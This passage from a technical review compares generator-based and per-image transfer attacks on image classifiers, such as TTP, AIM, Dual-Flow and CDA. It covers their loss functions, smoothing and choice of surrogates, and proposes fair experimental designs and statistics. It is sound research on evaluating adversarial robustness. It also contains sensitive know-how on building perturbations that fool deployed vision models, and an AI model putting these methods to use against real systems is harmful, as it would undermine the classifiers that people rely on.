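$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{match} + \mathcal{L}_{aug} + \mathcal{L}_{sim}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{aug}$ is the same loss for copies of the training images that the attacker has randomly rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured before the generator alters them. $\mathcal{L}_{sim}$ compares relationships within a batch. For the altered images, the attacker computes the cosine between the surrogate's outputs for image $i$ and for the altered copy of image $j$. For the target photographs, the cosine is between photographs $i$ and $j$. A softmax turns each row of cosines into probabilities, $\bar S^s$ for the altered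 images and $\bar S^t$ for the targets, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{sim} = \sum_{i,j} \left[\bar S^t_{ij}\log\frac{\bar S^t_{ij}}{\bar S^s_{ij}} + \bar S^s_{ij}\log\frac{\bar S^s_{ij}}{\bar S^t_{ij}}\right]$$

Naseer and colleagues argue, much as Wu and Fu did, that matching a distribution avoids the surrogate's class boundaries. This is only partly true with an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, because its outputs are scores for the 1,000 labels and $p(x)$ is its list of label probabilities, so $\mathcal{L}_{match}$ resembles cross-entropy with a softer target. Cross-entropy pushes the probability of "great grey owl" towards 1, while $\mathcal{L}_{match}$ pushes the label probabilities towards those that real owl photographs receive, including a little for other birds. The argument is stronger for their test with MoCo, a network trained without labels, whose features still gave better targeted transfer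 than the older losses did with a surrogate trained with labels.

The generator design was the same as in the earlier attacks. With a budget of 16/255, victims gave the target label at these rates, averaged over ten target classes:

| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | Relativistic | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | 16.2% | 16.3% | 45.8% |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-152 | 5.9% | 5.7% | 27.2% |
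| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 71.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 64.9% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

TTP helped most when the surrogate was poor. Replacing VGG-19 with ResNet-50 helped even more than replacing the loss, so we can learn very little about either attack by comparing attacks that use different surrogates. VGG-19 gives 45.5% on DenseNet-121 and 26.7% on ResNet-152, and training on paintings instead of photographs barely changed these results.

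TTP also adds smoothing and random alterations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the matching loss. Naseer and colleagues isolated it on a harder victim, a VGG-16 trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles, where $\mathcal{L}_{match}$ alone more than doubled the success of either older loss. The random alterations brought another large improvement. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to an ordinary VGG-16, they raised average success from 63.5% to 78.8%, but the effect depended heavily on the target. Success for "hippopotamus" rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while success for "great grey owl" went from 56.5% to 56.7%. Xie and colleagues' per-image attack also gains from random alterations, so this part of TTP isn't specific to generators.

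### Smooth, low-frequency output

If a perturbation's fine patterns are specific to one network, as Wu and Fu suspected, blurring the perturbation should weaken the attack on the surrogate model and strengthen it on victim models.

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* includes a direct test. After training generators on Inception-v3, the researchers blurred the output with a small Gaussian filter, three pixels wide, before clipping it to a budget of 16/255. These are average success rates on three ordinary victims and three adversarially trained ones:

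| Training images | Blurred | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | No | 99.5% | 69.6% |
| Paintings | Yes | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | No | 98.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Yes | 92.6% | 75.3% |

Blurring made transfer slightly worse on ordinary victim models and much better on adversarially trained ones. Wider filters weakened the attack on both. For generators trained on comics, the results with blurring on adversarially trained victims are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for a different attack in the same table.

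The same split appeared during training. Early on, the generator's output was smoother and transferred better to an adversarially trained network. As training continued, the output developed strong local patterns, and transfer to the ordinary version of that network rose while transfer to the adversarially trained version fell. Ordinary networks are evidently sensitive to some of the same fine patterns, so removing those patterns reduces transfer between them.

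Here the generators trained without the blur, so they couldn't adapt to it. TTP applies the same kind of filter during training, and Naseer and colleagues report a modest improvement from it. Training with the filter means the generator can learn patterns that survive blurring.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that low-frequency perturbations transfer better. The attack searches for each adversarial example in the compressed representation used by an image generator. Its perturbations had much more of their energy in low frequencies than those of other recent attacks, and they usually transferred better. But this doesn't show that the low frequencies caused the better transfer. Smoothing the perturbation in the compressed representation every ten steps lowered the average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%.

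This fall isn't clean evidence against low frequencies either, because smoothing also shrank the perturbation. Shaar and colleagues report distortion as PSNR, a logarithmic scale that converts to root-mean-square size:

$$\text{size} = 255 \times 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$$

By this formula, smoothing reduced the typical change from about 26 to about 18 steps out of 255. A smaller perturbation would probably transfer less, whatever its frequencies. A proper test would rescale the smoothed perturbation to its original size.

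Nakka and Salzmann's results also suggest that smoother perturbations don't always transfer better. Their feature-level generators cover the image with repeating, texture-like patterns, which transferred better than the output of generators trained on labels.

### Adding a guiding image to the generator

Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, changed the generator's architecture. Along with the photograph to be altered, their generator receives a guiding image, which for a targeted attack is a photograph of the target class. A module between the generator's layers resizes the guiding image to match the activations $h$, and small convolutional layers compute a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$ from it:

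$$h' = (1+\alpha)\,h + \beta$$

Wu and Fu's generator used a fooling image in a similar way, but it applied a single scale and shift to each channel, while AIM varies both across the picture. The idea is that a generator trained on one surrogate learns the target class only as that surrogate represents it, and a real example adds information about the class that this representation lacks.

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, AIM averaged 61.5% targeted success over ten networks (including the surrogate) and three target classes, compared with 42.6% for TTP. On the three vision transformers, AIM averaged 21.0% and TTP 5.8%. But AIM also added two new losses. One pulls the surrogate's output scores for the altered image towards those for the guiding image and away from those for the original, and the other does the same with middle-layer features. The module averaged 16.5% with only the score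 loss and 42.1% with only the feature loss, so with either loss alone it was no better than TTP, which has no such module.

Li and colleagues never removed the module while keeping both losses, so they did not isolate its contribution. The closest comparison is in their untargeted attacks from VGG-16, where the networks' accuracy was 46.2% under BIA and 44.7% under AIM with only a feature-disruption loss similar to BIA's. Adding a second loss to AIM lowered accuracy to 38.8%. If the two feature losses are equivalent, the module lowered accuracy by less than two points and the second loss by about six. The module also more than doubles the number of parameters in the generator, so even a gain from the architecture could come from the added parameters rather than the guiding image.

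The choice of guiding image matters, at least for "great grey owl", the only target class Li and colleagues tested. Random guides gave an average of 57.2%, and hand-picked typical ones gave 62.6% to 65.1%. The generator therefore uses the guide, but we can't tell from this how well it would do without one.

### Pretraining in the surrogate

A generator can also benefit from the earlier training of its surrogate model. Wu and colleagues kept the usual generator but trained it against two vision transformers, DINO and MAE, that had learned from ImageNet without labels. DINO learned to give matching representations to different views of an image, and MAE learned to fill in missing patches. Labels reduce a photograph to one category, so networks trained without them may keep more general features. DINO tends to represent overall shape and MAE local texture, so Wu and colleagues expected the two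 to complement each other.

The attack, dSVA, lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered images' features. It uses the internal quantities from which a transformer computes attention, and it gives more weight to the patches that receive most attention. With a budget of 10/255, the averages over twelve victims were as follows:

| Surrogate | Attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|
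| Vision transformer trained with labels | Relativistic loss | 75.6% |
| DINO | dSVA | 65.1% |
| MAE | dSVA | 66.4% |
| DINO and MAE together | dSVA | 79.5% |

Using both surrogates clearly helped. But each alone did worse than the ordinary transformer with an older loss, so the four-point advantage may come just from having two surrogates. A fair comparison would need a generator trained on two transformers that were themselves trained with labels, and Wu and colleagues' table doesn't include one. In any case, this kind of pretraining is a property of the surrogate, so a per-image attack could use the gradients of DINO and MAE just as well.

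### A generative prior without a learned mapping

Dual-Flow combined a direct mapping with a large pretrained image model, which left open whether the pretraining alone could explain its success. Shaar and colleagues' attack helps to separate the two. It uses the same version of Stable Diffusion, but only its autoencoder, and it trains nothing. The encoder turns a photograph into a compressed code $z_0$, and the decoder turns a code back into a picture. The attack starts at $z_0$ and adjusts the code for that one photograph, minimising

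$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(f_s(T(\mathrm{Dec}(z))), y)\big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; |\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big)$$

where $T$ is a random resizing and cropping and $n$ is the number of colour values. The decoder learned to produce natural-looking pictures, so small changes to the code tend to become coherent changes to the image. This is a per-image attack with 150 steps and four random alterations per step, or 600 surrogate gradients for each photograph.

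With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled eight victim models 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 82.2% for the best of seven other recent per-image attacks. The gap was much wider on the vision transformer ViT, at 71.3% against 49.5%. So an attacker can use a pretrained generative model to make attacks that transfer well, without learning any mapping.

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the generative model, because the formula enforces the budget only through a penalty, so images can exceed it. If no colour value changes by more than 16, the root-mean-square change can't exceed 16, which means a PSNR of at least 24.05. This attack averaged 22.26, or a typical change of about 20 steps, so many of its images must break the limit. Part of the change comes from the autoencoder, since encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack changes a typical colour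 value by about 13 steps, though this produced errors on only 10.2% of images.

In Shaar and colleagues' tests of the attack's other components, searching the compressed code without random alterations, penalty or smoothing gave 96.8%, and adding the alterations raised this to 98.1%. They call the alterations the main driver of transfer, but there was little room left for improvement. They didn't compare the attack with a search over pixels that used the same loss, steps, alterations and final distortion. An image model is neither sufficient nor necessary for good transfer. DiffAttack uses one but averaged only about 51% in the same tests, while OPS transfers well from ResNet-50 to ViT without one.

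### What a per-image attack could borrow

An attacker can use any of these losses in a per-image attack by replacing the generator's output with $x+\delta$. With Nakka and Salzmann's loss, the attack has to start from slight random noise, because at $\delta = 0$ the two sets of features are identical, so the distance between them is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. TTP's matching loss needs photographs of the target class but no generator.

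A per-image attack can use the same pretrained surrogates as a learned mapping. It can also smooth the gradient or the perturbation at each step, and use a guiding image as the reference for a feature-level loss. To keep the generator's architecture, an attacker could fit a generator to one photograph at a time, as Wu and Fu may have done.

Only the effect of training on many images is hard to reproduce in a per-image attack. Crops add some variety, and fine-tuning the surrogate on a large dataset, as DRA does, makes use of other images, but neither forces one set of parameters to work for every photograph. Only the direct mapping has that constraint, which is also the candidate with the least direct evidence. Nakka and Salzmann's generators did not improve noticeably with more than about 5,000 training images, and none of these experiments compared a generator trained on thousands of photographs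 with the same generator fitted to one, using the same loss, surrogate and budget.

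## How to test whether a direct mapping transfers better

To test the claim, a researcher should compare an attack that trains a generator with one that optimises each image separately, and keep everything else the same, including the surrogate, budget, test images, target classes and loss. Wu and Fu's comparison couldn't settle the question because the attacks differed in loss as well as mapping, and the baselines weren't designed to transfer.

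### Crossing the mapping with the loss and smoothing

A matched pair of attacks shows what the mapping does with one loss, but the answer may be different with another. The full experiment therefore combines three choices: a generator or per-image optimisation, an output-level or feature-level loss, and smoothing on or off. This makes eight attacks. Leaving smoothing aside for the moment, here are three made-up sets of success rates on a victim:

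| What matters | Per-image, output-level | Per-image, feature-level | Generator, output-level | Generator, feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the loss | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Only the mapping | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the combination | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

A researcher who compares an ordinary per-image attack with a feature-level generator sees 30% against 50% in all three cases, so the comparison can't tell them apart. The two middle columns can. In the last row, neither the loss nor the mapping helps by itself, and the interaction between them measures this:

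$$\big(T_{gen,feat} - T_{img,feat}\big) - \big(T_{gen,out} - T_{img,out}\big) = (50-30) - (30-30) = 20 \text{ points}$$

where $T$ is the success rate on the victim. In the other two rows the interaction is zero.

To test whether smoothness explains the generator's advantage, the researcher applies the same small smoothing filter to the perturbation at every step of the per-image attack and throughout the generator's training. The filter also shrinks the perturbation, so the researcher has to scale it back to its original size. If the per-image attack then transfers as well as the generator, and the generator transfers as well as it did before, the advantage came from the generator's smoother output. If the gap between them stays the same, smoothness doesn't explain it.

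A universal perturbation, which is a single pattern added to every image, is a useful control if it is trained with the same loss on the same images as the generator. If it transfers as well as the generator, then taking the image as input contributes nothing to transfer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, re-tested 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the attacks was CDA, a generator trained with a relativistic loss, which was introduced in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. The victim models labelled almost all of CDA's images "harp", which suggests that it adds much the same pattern to every photograph.

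These differences don't show if every attack succeeds nearly all the time. Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues found that the input-diversity attack of Xie and colleagues fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images, while Nakka and Salzmann's feature-level generator fooled it on 99.6%. Against a vision transformer, the two attacks succeeded on 36.9% and 72.5% of images, respectively. The experiment needs victim models, or a perturbation budget, that keep the success rates well away from both 0% and 100%.

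### From one training image to all of them

If the generator benefits from learning on many images, how well its attacks transfer should change with the number of training images. A researcher can test this by training the same network with the same loss on 1, 100, 10,000 and all 1.2 million of ImageNet's training photographs.

For the smallest training set, a single image, the researcher can fit a fresh copy of the network to each test image. This makes a per-image attack that searches over the generator's parameters instead of over colour values. It is more informative than training a generator on one photograph and testing it on others, which would probably fail for uninteresting reasons. For the next size, the researcher can split 1,000 test images into ten groups of 100 and train one generator on each group. For larger sizes, the researcher can add other photographs to the test images.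 Every generator is then tested only on images it was trained on, and only the number of other images sharing its parameters changes.

The possible results have different meanings:

- **A jump between the ordinary per-image attack and the single-image generator, then no change:** the structure of the network helps, and learning from other images doesn't.
- **A steady rise with the number of images:** learning one mapping for many images helps, which is what the claim needs.
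- **A fall:** sharing parameters costs more than it gains. Wu and Fu's figures look like this, although their two versions also differed in distortion.

Nakka and Salzmann's generators stopped improving at around 5,000 images, so most of any rise in transfer should come before 10,000, and training on the full set is mainly a check that transfer doesn't rise later. Running the same generators on photographs outside the training set measures how much transfer the attacker loses by not fitting to the image being attacked.

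The single-image case takes half a million surrogate gradients (500 updates for each of 1,000 photographs), somewhat more than the minimum for training Dual-Flow. Running fewer updates to save computation would bias the series in favour of the larger training sets.

### Giving the per-image attack fair settings

A per-image attack can look weak because it ran for too few steps or too many. Zhao and colleagues plotted success against the number of steps and found that momentum attacks peaked within ten steps, and that running them longer sometimes made transfer worse. Attacks that alter the input, disrupt features or modify the surrogate were still improving after ten steps, so Zhao and colleagues ran those for 50. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows ten steps, which may stop many attacks too early.

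The number of altered copies per step matters as well. Zhao and colleagues compared input diversity with VT, a later attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim:

| Attack | Copies per step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VT | 20 | 68.6% |
| Input diversity | 1 | 65.4% |
| Input diversity | 20 | 76.5% |

Earlier evaluations compared the newer attacks, using several copies, with older ones using a single copy. When both use the same number of copies, the older attack does better by eight points. Zhao and colleagues found that only about half of the comparisons in earlier work were fair. Li et al. (2023) made similar criticisms in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* and re-tested more than 30 methods.

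The clipping limit used to train a generator also needs attention, because it can differ from the test budget. For the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, raising the training limit from 4 to 32 changed the success rate at a test budget of 16 by about 25 points. Training limits of 8 to 16 worked best at every test budget. Nobody has explained why the best limit doesn't always match the test budget, as one would expect it to.

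The matched experiment tests whether the mapping causes better transfer. An attacker choosing a method needs to know whether the best generator beats the best per-image attack. In that comparison, each method should use whatever loss and alterations suit it. Per-image attacks keep improving. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li et al., 2025) reports a single-surrogate attack with a transfer success rate 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

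### Surrogates and queries

It is important to use the same surrogates for both attacks, because published attacks vary widely in how many they use. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) re-tested attacks that optimise an image against several surrogates, send it to the victim, and use the victim's answer to adjust each surrogate's weight. The eight published attacks it listed used between 3 and 20 surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), for example, reported that 20 surrogates were enough for targeted attacks to succeed with an average of three queries.

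The re-test covered 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks succeeded often when the surrogates came from the same family as the victim, and far less often when they came from another. Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the reported gains came from similar surrogates rather than the attacks' design. In their summary of the main results, they report that the existing methods did worse than simple baselines in every scenario.

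The choice of surrogates can matter more than their number. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023), an attack with three carefully selected surrogates scored higher than one with 20. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with several different surrogates, because an advantage that appears only with VGG-19 may be due to that model and not to the direct mapping.

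The queries turned out to be unnecessary. Giving every surrogate equal weight and asking the victim only whether the image had worked did better than using its answers to adjust the weights. Part of the explanation may be that checking gives the attacker several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, at least one of five would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1-0.3)^5 = 0.83$$

Repeated attempts on the same photograph aren't independent, so they raise the success rate less than independent attempts would, but the gain could still exceed any effect of a direct mapping. A test of transfer should therefore allow each attack one adversarial image per photograph and no feedback from the victim model.

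### Choosing the victims

Victim models should come from several architecture families. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks on 18 victims. An attack equivalent to I-FGSM, run on ResNet-50, fooled DenseNet-121 on 49.0% of images but the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on only 2.3%. The ranking of attacks also changed with the victim. LinBP, which changes how gradients pass back through the surrogate, beat SGM, which favours gradients from the surrogate's skip connections, on DenseNet-121 (92.9% to 84.6%) but lost to it on ViT-B/16 (9.5% to 13.4%).

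Anyone testing a generator has to rerun the per-image attack on the same files, because baseline results from different papers can vary widely. At the same budget of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report 79.6% for the plain iterative attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, while Yu and colleagues report 49.0%. Both tested 5,000 images, but the trained copies of the networks or the details of the attack may have differed. The gap of about 30 points is larger than most of the gains that papers report for new methods.

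Defended victims belong in the test because transfer to ordinary models says little about them. On CIFAR-10, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports a transfer rate of 63.5% from five surrogates to an ordinary network and 9.5% to a robust one. But one defence isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues put two purifiers in front of the victim, which try to remove the perturbation before classification. NRP is a network trained on smooth, large-scale perturbations, while DiffPure adds random noise and removes it with a diffusion model:

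| Attack | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| PI (per-image, with momentum) | 93.3% | 20.4% |
| CDA (generator) | 3.9% | 62.0% |

A researcher would conclude that the per-image attack transfers far better after testing only NRP, but the opposite after testing only DiffPure. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to each purifier removing the kind of perturbation it was built for.

The researcher also has to keep some victim models out of all tuning. If a victim's results are used to choose the layer for the loss, the number of steps or when to stop training, they no longer measure transfer to an unseen model. The simplest approach is to tune on two or three models and report results only on the others. The tuning models should cover more than one family, or the chosen settings will work better on victims that resemble them.

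### Which images and results to count

The success rate should count only photographs that the victim classifies correctly when clean:

$$T_v = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f_v(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f_v(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f_v(x_i) = y_i\big]}$$

Zhao and colleagues report a 22.1% success rate for the plain iterative attack against an adversarially trained model. That model already misclassifies 22.2% of the clean photographs, so the attack had essentially no effect. CDA's success rate against the same model was 26.0%. If the photographs misclassified when clean stayed misclassified, CDA fooled the model on about 5% of the rest.

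Transfer averages should exclude white-box results, but the ten-network averages for AIM and TTP include them. Suppose two attacks both succeed 50% of the time on nine victims, but one fools the surrogate every time and the other 60% of the time. Including the surrogate makes their averages 55% and 51%, even though they transfer equally well. Even without the surrogate, an average depends on which victims are included. For example, an average over four ResNets and a transformer mostly measures transfer to ResNets. Reporting a separate figure for each victim avoids this problem.

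### The same budget can hide different distortions

Two attacks with a budget of 16/255 may change the image by very different amounts. Zhao and colleagues report the average distortion of each attack, again as PSNR, which converts to these root-mean-square sizes:

| Attack | Kind | PSNR | Typical change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | Per-image | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Input diversity | Per-image | 28.0 | 10.2 |
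| Nakka and Salzmann | Generator | 25.4 | 13.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Per-image | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| CDA | Generator | 24.2 | 15.7 |

CDA changes almost every colour value by nearly the maximum allowed, and its perturbations are more than 50% larger than those of the plain attack. Ten graduate students who judged pairs of images also rated the generators' images worst in quality. Perturbation size can't fully explain the generators' transfer, since MI-FGSM makes larger changes than Nakka and Salzmann's generator but fooled the vision transformer on only 31.4% of images, compared with 72.5% for the generator. The difference in size could still account for part of a gap.

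One correction is to scale down the larger perturbations. Multiplying CDA's perturbations by 0.64 would make them the same size as the plain attack's and keep them within the budget. This slightly disadvantages the generator, which wasn't trained for that size. A better way is to run both attacks at several budgets and compare their success at equal root-mean-square size.

Several budgets are worth having anyway, because the ranking can depend on the one chosen. These are success rates from ResNet-50 to the vision transformer, which misclassifies 5.3% of the photographs when clean:

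| Attack | Kind | Budget 16/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | Per-image | 36.9% | 20.7% |
| FIA (disrupts important features) | Per-image | 61.8% | 26.2% |
| Nakka and Salzmann | Generator | 72.5% | 22.9% |
| CDA | Generator | 82.1% | 15.9% |

CDA goes from first to last when the budget is halved. The two sets of results are clearly inconsistent on how generators compare with per-image attacks, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as consistent.

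### Sampling error and paired comparison

A success rate measured on $N$ photographs has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{T(1-T)}{N}}$$

For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 9.8 percentage points with 100 images, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 5,000. Zhao and colleagues could test only 100 images per attack on Google's commercial image classifier. The plain attack scored 55% and input diversity 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Nakka and Salzmann's generator scored 94%, a lead too large to be chance.

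When both attacks run on the same photographs, the researcher can do better than compare two separate rates. Some photographs are easy to attack and some are hard, and this affects both attacks alike. Only the photographs on which they differ carry information about which is better. Take a made-up test on 1,000 photographs:

| | Per-image attack succeeds | Per-image attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator succeeds** | 450 | 80 |
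| **Generator fails** | 50 | 420 |

The generator succeeds on 53% and the per-image attack on 50%. If these rates came from two separate samples, the margin on the difference would be 4.4 points, so a lead of 3 would mean little. With $b = 80$ and $c = 50$ for the two kinds of disagreement, the paired estimate and its margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{N} = 3.0 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = 2.2 \text{ points}$$

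The same data now show a small but real advantage on this victim model. The calculation requires the outcome for every photograph, so nobody can do it from published averages.

### Variation between training runs

The paired margin describes one trained generator. Another generator, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, may find a different pattern and transfer better or worse. Suppose five training runs give success rates of 48%, 50%, 52%, 55% and 60%, and the per-image attack scores 50%. The average is 53%, but with so few runs its 95% margin is 5.8 points:

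$$2.78 \times \frac{4.7}{\sqrt{5}} = 5.8$$

The standard deviation of the five rates is 4.7, and 2.78 replaces 1.96 because there are only five rates. Testing on more photographs wouldn't narrow this margin much, since it comes from variation between training runs. A researcher who had trained only the last generator would have reported a ten-point advantage with a small margin of error, because a single run can't show that variation.

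According to Zhao and colleagues, none of the original papers on the 23 attacks they tested includes a statistical analysis. They repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 photographs. Sixteen attacks gave identical results each time, and the rest had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. The generators are among the sixteen, because a trained generator always gives the same output for the same image. The repeats therefore measure the randomness in running an attack but not the randomness in training a generator, which is the larger concern for a direct mapping.

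The results of targeted attacks also vary with the target class. TTP's results varied widely between targets, so a test on ten target classes gives closer to ten independent observations than ten thousand, no matter how many photographs the researcher uses for each class.

Testing the four matched pairs of attacks on ten victims gives 40 comparisons. Even if the mapping had no effect, about two of them would pass a 95% test by chance. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand which comparison will settle the question, for example the average difference over all the unseen victims with a feature-level loss and no smoothing, and treat the other results as exploratory.

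## What comparisons of the two kinds of attack have found

Published comparisons disagree widely. In one set of tests, a generator beat the best per-image attack by 70 percentage points. In another, a simple per-image attack matched or beat a generator in most settings. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which surrogate models and per-image attacks were used.

### Dual-Flow against per-image attacks

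The largest reported advantage for a direct mapping comes from Dual-Flow, the generator built from Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs with eight target classes and a budget of 16/255. They ran each attack from two surrogates and averaged its targeted success over six other convolutional networks:

| Attack | Kind | Success on Inception-v3 itself | Transfer from Inception-v3 | Success on ResNet-152 itself | Transfer from ResNet-152 |
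|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Per-image | 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Logit | Per-image | 99.6% | 3.2% | 95.7% | 9.9% |
| SU | Per-image | 99.6% | 4.3% | 95.1% | 12.8% |
| C-GSP | Generator | 93.4% | 51.1% | 93.2% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | Generator | 96.0% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 58.4% |
| Dual-Flow | Generator | 90.1% | 74.0% | 92.4% | 70.8% |

Logit maximises the target's raw score instead of using cross-entropy. SU is the crop-based attack of Wei and colleagues, combined here with the same raw-score loss. C-GSP and CGNC each use one generator for many target classes. C-GSP's generator receives the target only as a label, and *CLIP-Guided Networks for Transferable Targeted Attacks* argues that such a generator can learn about the class only from the surrogate. CGNC instead uses text encoded by CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

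Dual-Flow has the lowest success on the surrogate and the highest transfer of any attack in the table. Pretraining could explain much of the gain from C-GSP to Dual-Flow, but it can't explain the whole gap between generators and per-image attacks, because C-GSP reached 51.1% from Inception-v3 with only a class label.

The results for individual victim models fit that explanation. With Inception-v3 as the source model, C-GSP succeeded 67% of the time on the closely related Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, but only 40% to 46% of the time on the other four networks. Dual-Flow's success rate was highest on DenseNet-121, at 82.6%, and was 66.8% on Inception-ResNet-v2. Before clipping, Dual-Flow's images kept the layout and colours of the photograph but looked more like the target class, and the clipped perturbations still contained recognisable patterns of that class. Stable Diffusion probably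 supplied some of the information about what the class looks like.

Dual-Flow also did well on six networks trained to be more robust. With Inception-v3 as the source model, its average success rate was 63%, compared with 29% for CGNC and 1% for SU. On the two adversarially trained networks among the six, its success rate was about 55%, more than twice CGNC's.

Dual-Flow's lead over earlier generators is smaller when each generator handles only one class. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Dual-Flow separately for each target and compared it with a single-target version of CGNC. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC's transfer rate rose to 70.0%, against 76.8% for Dual-Flow. With ResNet-152, they report 68.8% for CGNC and 76.1% for Dual-Flow, but the Dual-Flow average includes success on the surrogate. Over the six victims alone, it is 73.2%. Dual-Flow therefore leads CGNC by 7 points from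 Inception-v3 and 4 from ResNet-152, compared with 21 and 12 when one generator handles many classes, so much of its advantage comes from fitting many targets into one network.

The per-image baselines are the weak part of this comparison. SU was the strongest of them, but Wei and colleagues found that it added little to the raw-score loss. They suggest this is because the raw score can grow without limit and so dominates the similarity term, which can't. They also found that adding SU to other attacks always improved transfer, but Chen and colleagues' table includes none of those combinations.

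### Giving the per-image attack more steps

TTP, the generator trained to match photographs of a target class, also began with a large lead over per-image attacks. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, 81.6% of its adversarial images transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 19.4% for Po+Trip, the best per-image attack they tried. Po+Trip uses a loss designed for targeted attacks.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that such tests made per-image attacks look weak by stopping too early, typically after 20 steps or fewer. They combined momentum, random resizing and a smoothed gradient, then compared cross-entropy with the raw-score loss, again from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

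| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Raw score | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The choice of loss hardly seems to matter after 20 steps but makes a difference of 30 points after 300. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a similar 44.9% for cross-entropy on the same pair of networks, so the gain from the raw score isn't due to an unusually weak baseline.

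Zhao, Liu and Larson explain the gain by how strongly each loss pushes on the target's score $z_t$:

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

where $p_t$ is the surrogate's probability for the target. When $p_t$ reaches 0.99, the push from cross-entropy is a hundredth as strong as the push from the raw score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a weaker gradient still produces a full step. The direction also differs. Cross-entropy pushes down the other labels as strongly as it pushes up the target, which may tie the perturbation to whichever labels this surrogate finds plausible.

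Zhao, Liu and Larson then compared the raw-score attack with TTP directly. Both attacks used the same surrogates, the same 1,000 photographs and the ten target classes from TTP's own evaluation:

| Budget | Surrogate | Victim | TTP | Raw-score attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16/255 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| 16/255 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
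| 16/255 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| 8/255 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| 8/255 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

TTP did better only with a single surrogate and the larger budget, and its lead there was 4 to 6 points, compared with about 60 in the earlier tests. With four surrogates, the per-image attack did better in every case.

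Zhao, Liu and Larson suspect that TTP performs poorly at the smaller budget because it relies on drawing patterns of the target class, which require larger perturbations. The perturbation limit used in training may also have contributed. The file names of the generators that Naseer, Khan and colleagues released list the surrogate, the training images, the number of epochs and the target, but not the budget. If the comparison used the same generators at both budgets, the TTP results at 8/255 came from generators trained for 16/255.

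Extra computation doesn't explain the per-image attack's success. Training a TTP generator for one target class takes 2 million surrogate gradients, because it makes 20 passes over 50,000 photographs and an altered copy of each. The per-image attack takes 300 gradients per photograph, or 300,000 for all 1,000 photographs. TTP would need fewer gradients only when attacking more than about 6,700 photographs per target class.

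Later per-image methods may have removed TTP's remaining lead. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* describes a way to fine-tune finished adversarial examples. For examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, fine-tuning raised the cross-entropy attack's success rate from 44.9% to 66.3% and improved the raw-score attack by about ten percent. The raw-score attack's gain would be enough to overtake TTP if it carried over to TTP's ten target classes.

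### Separating the mapping from the loss

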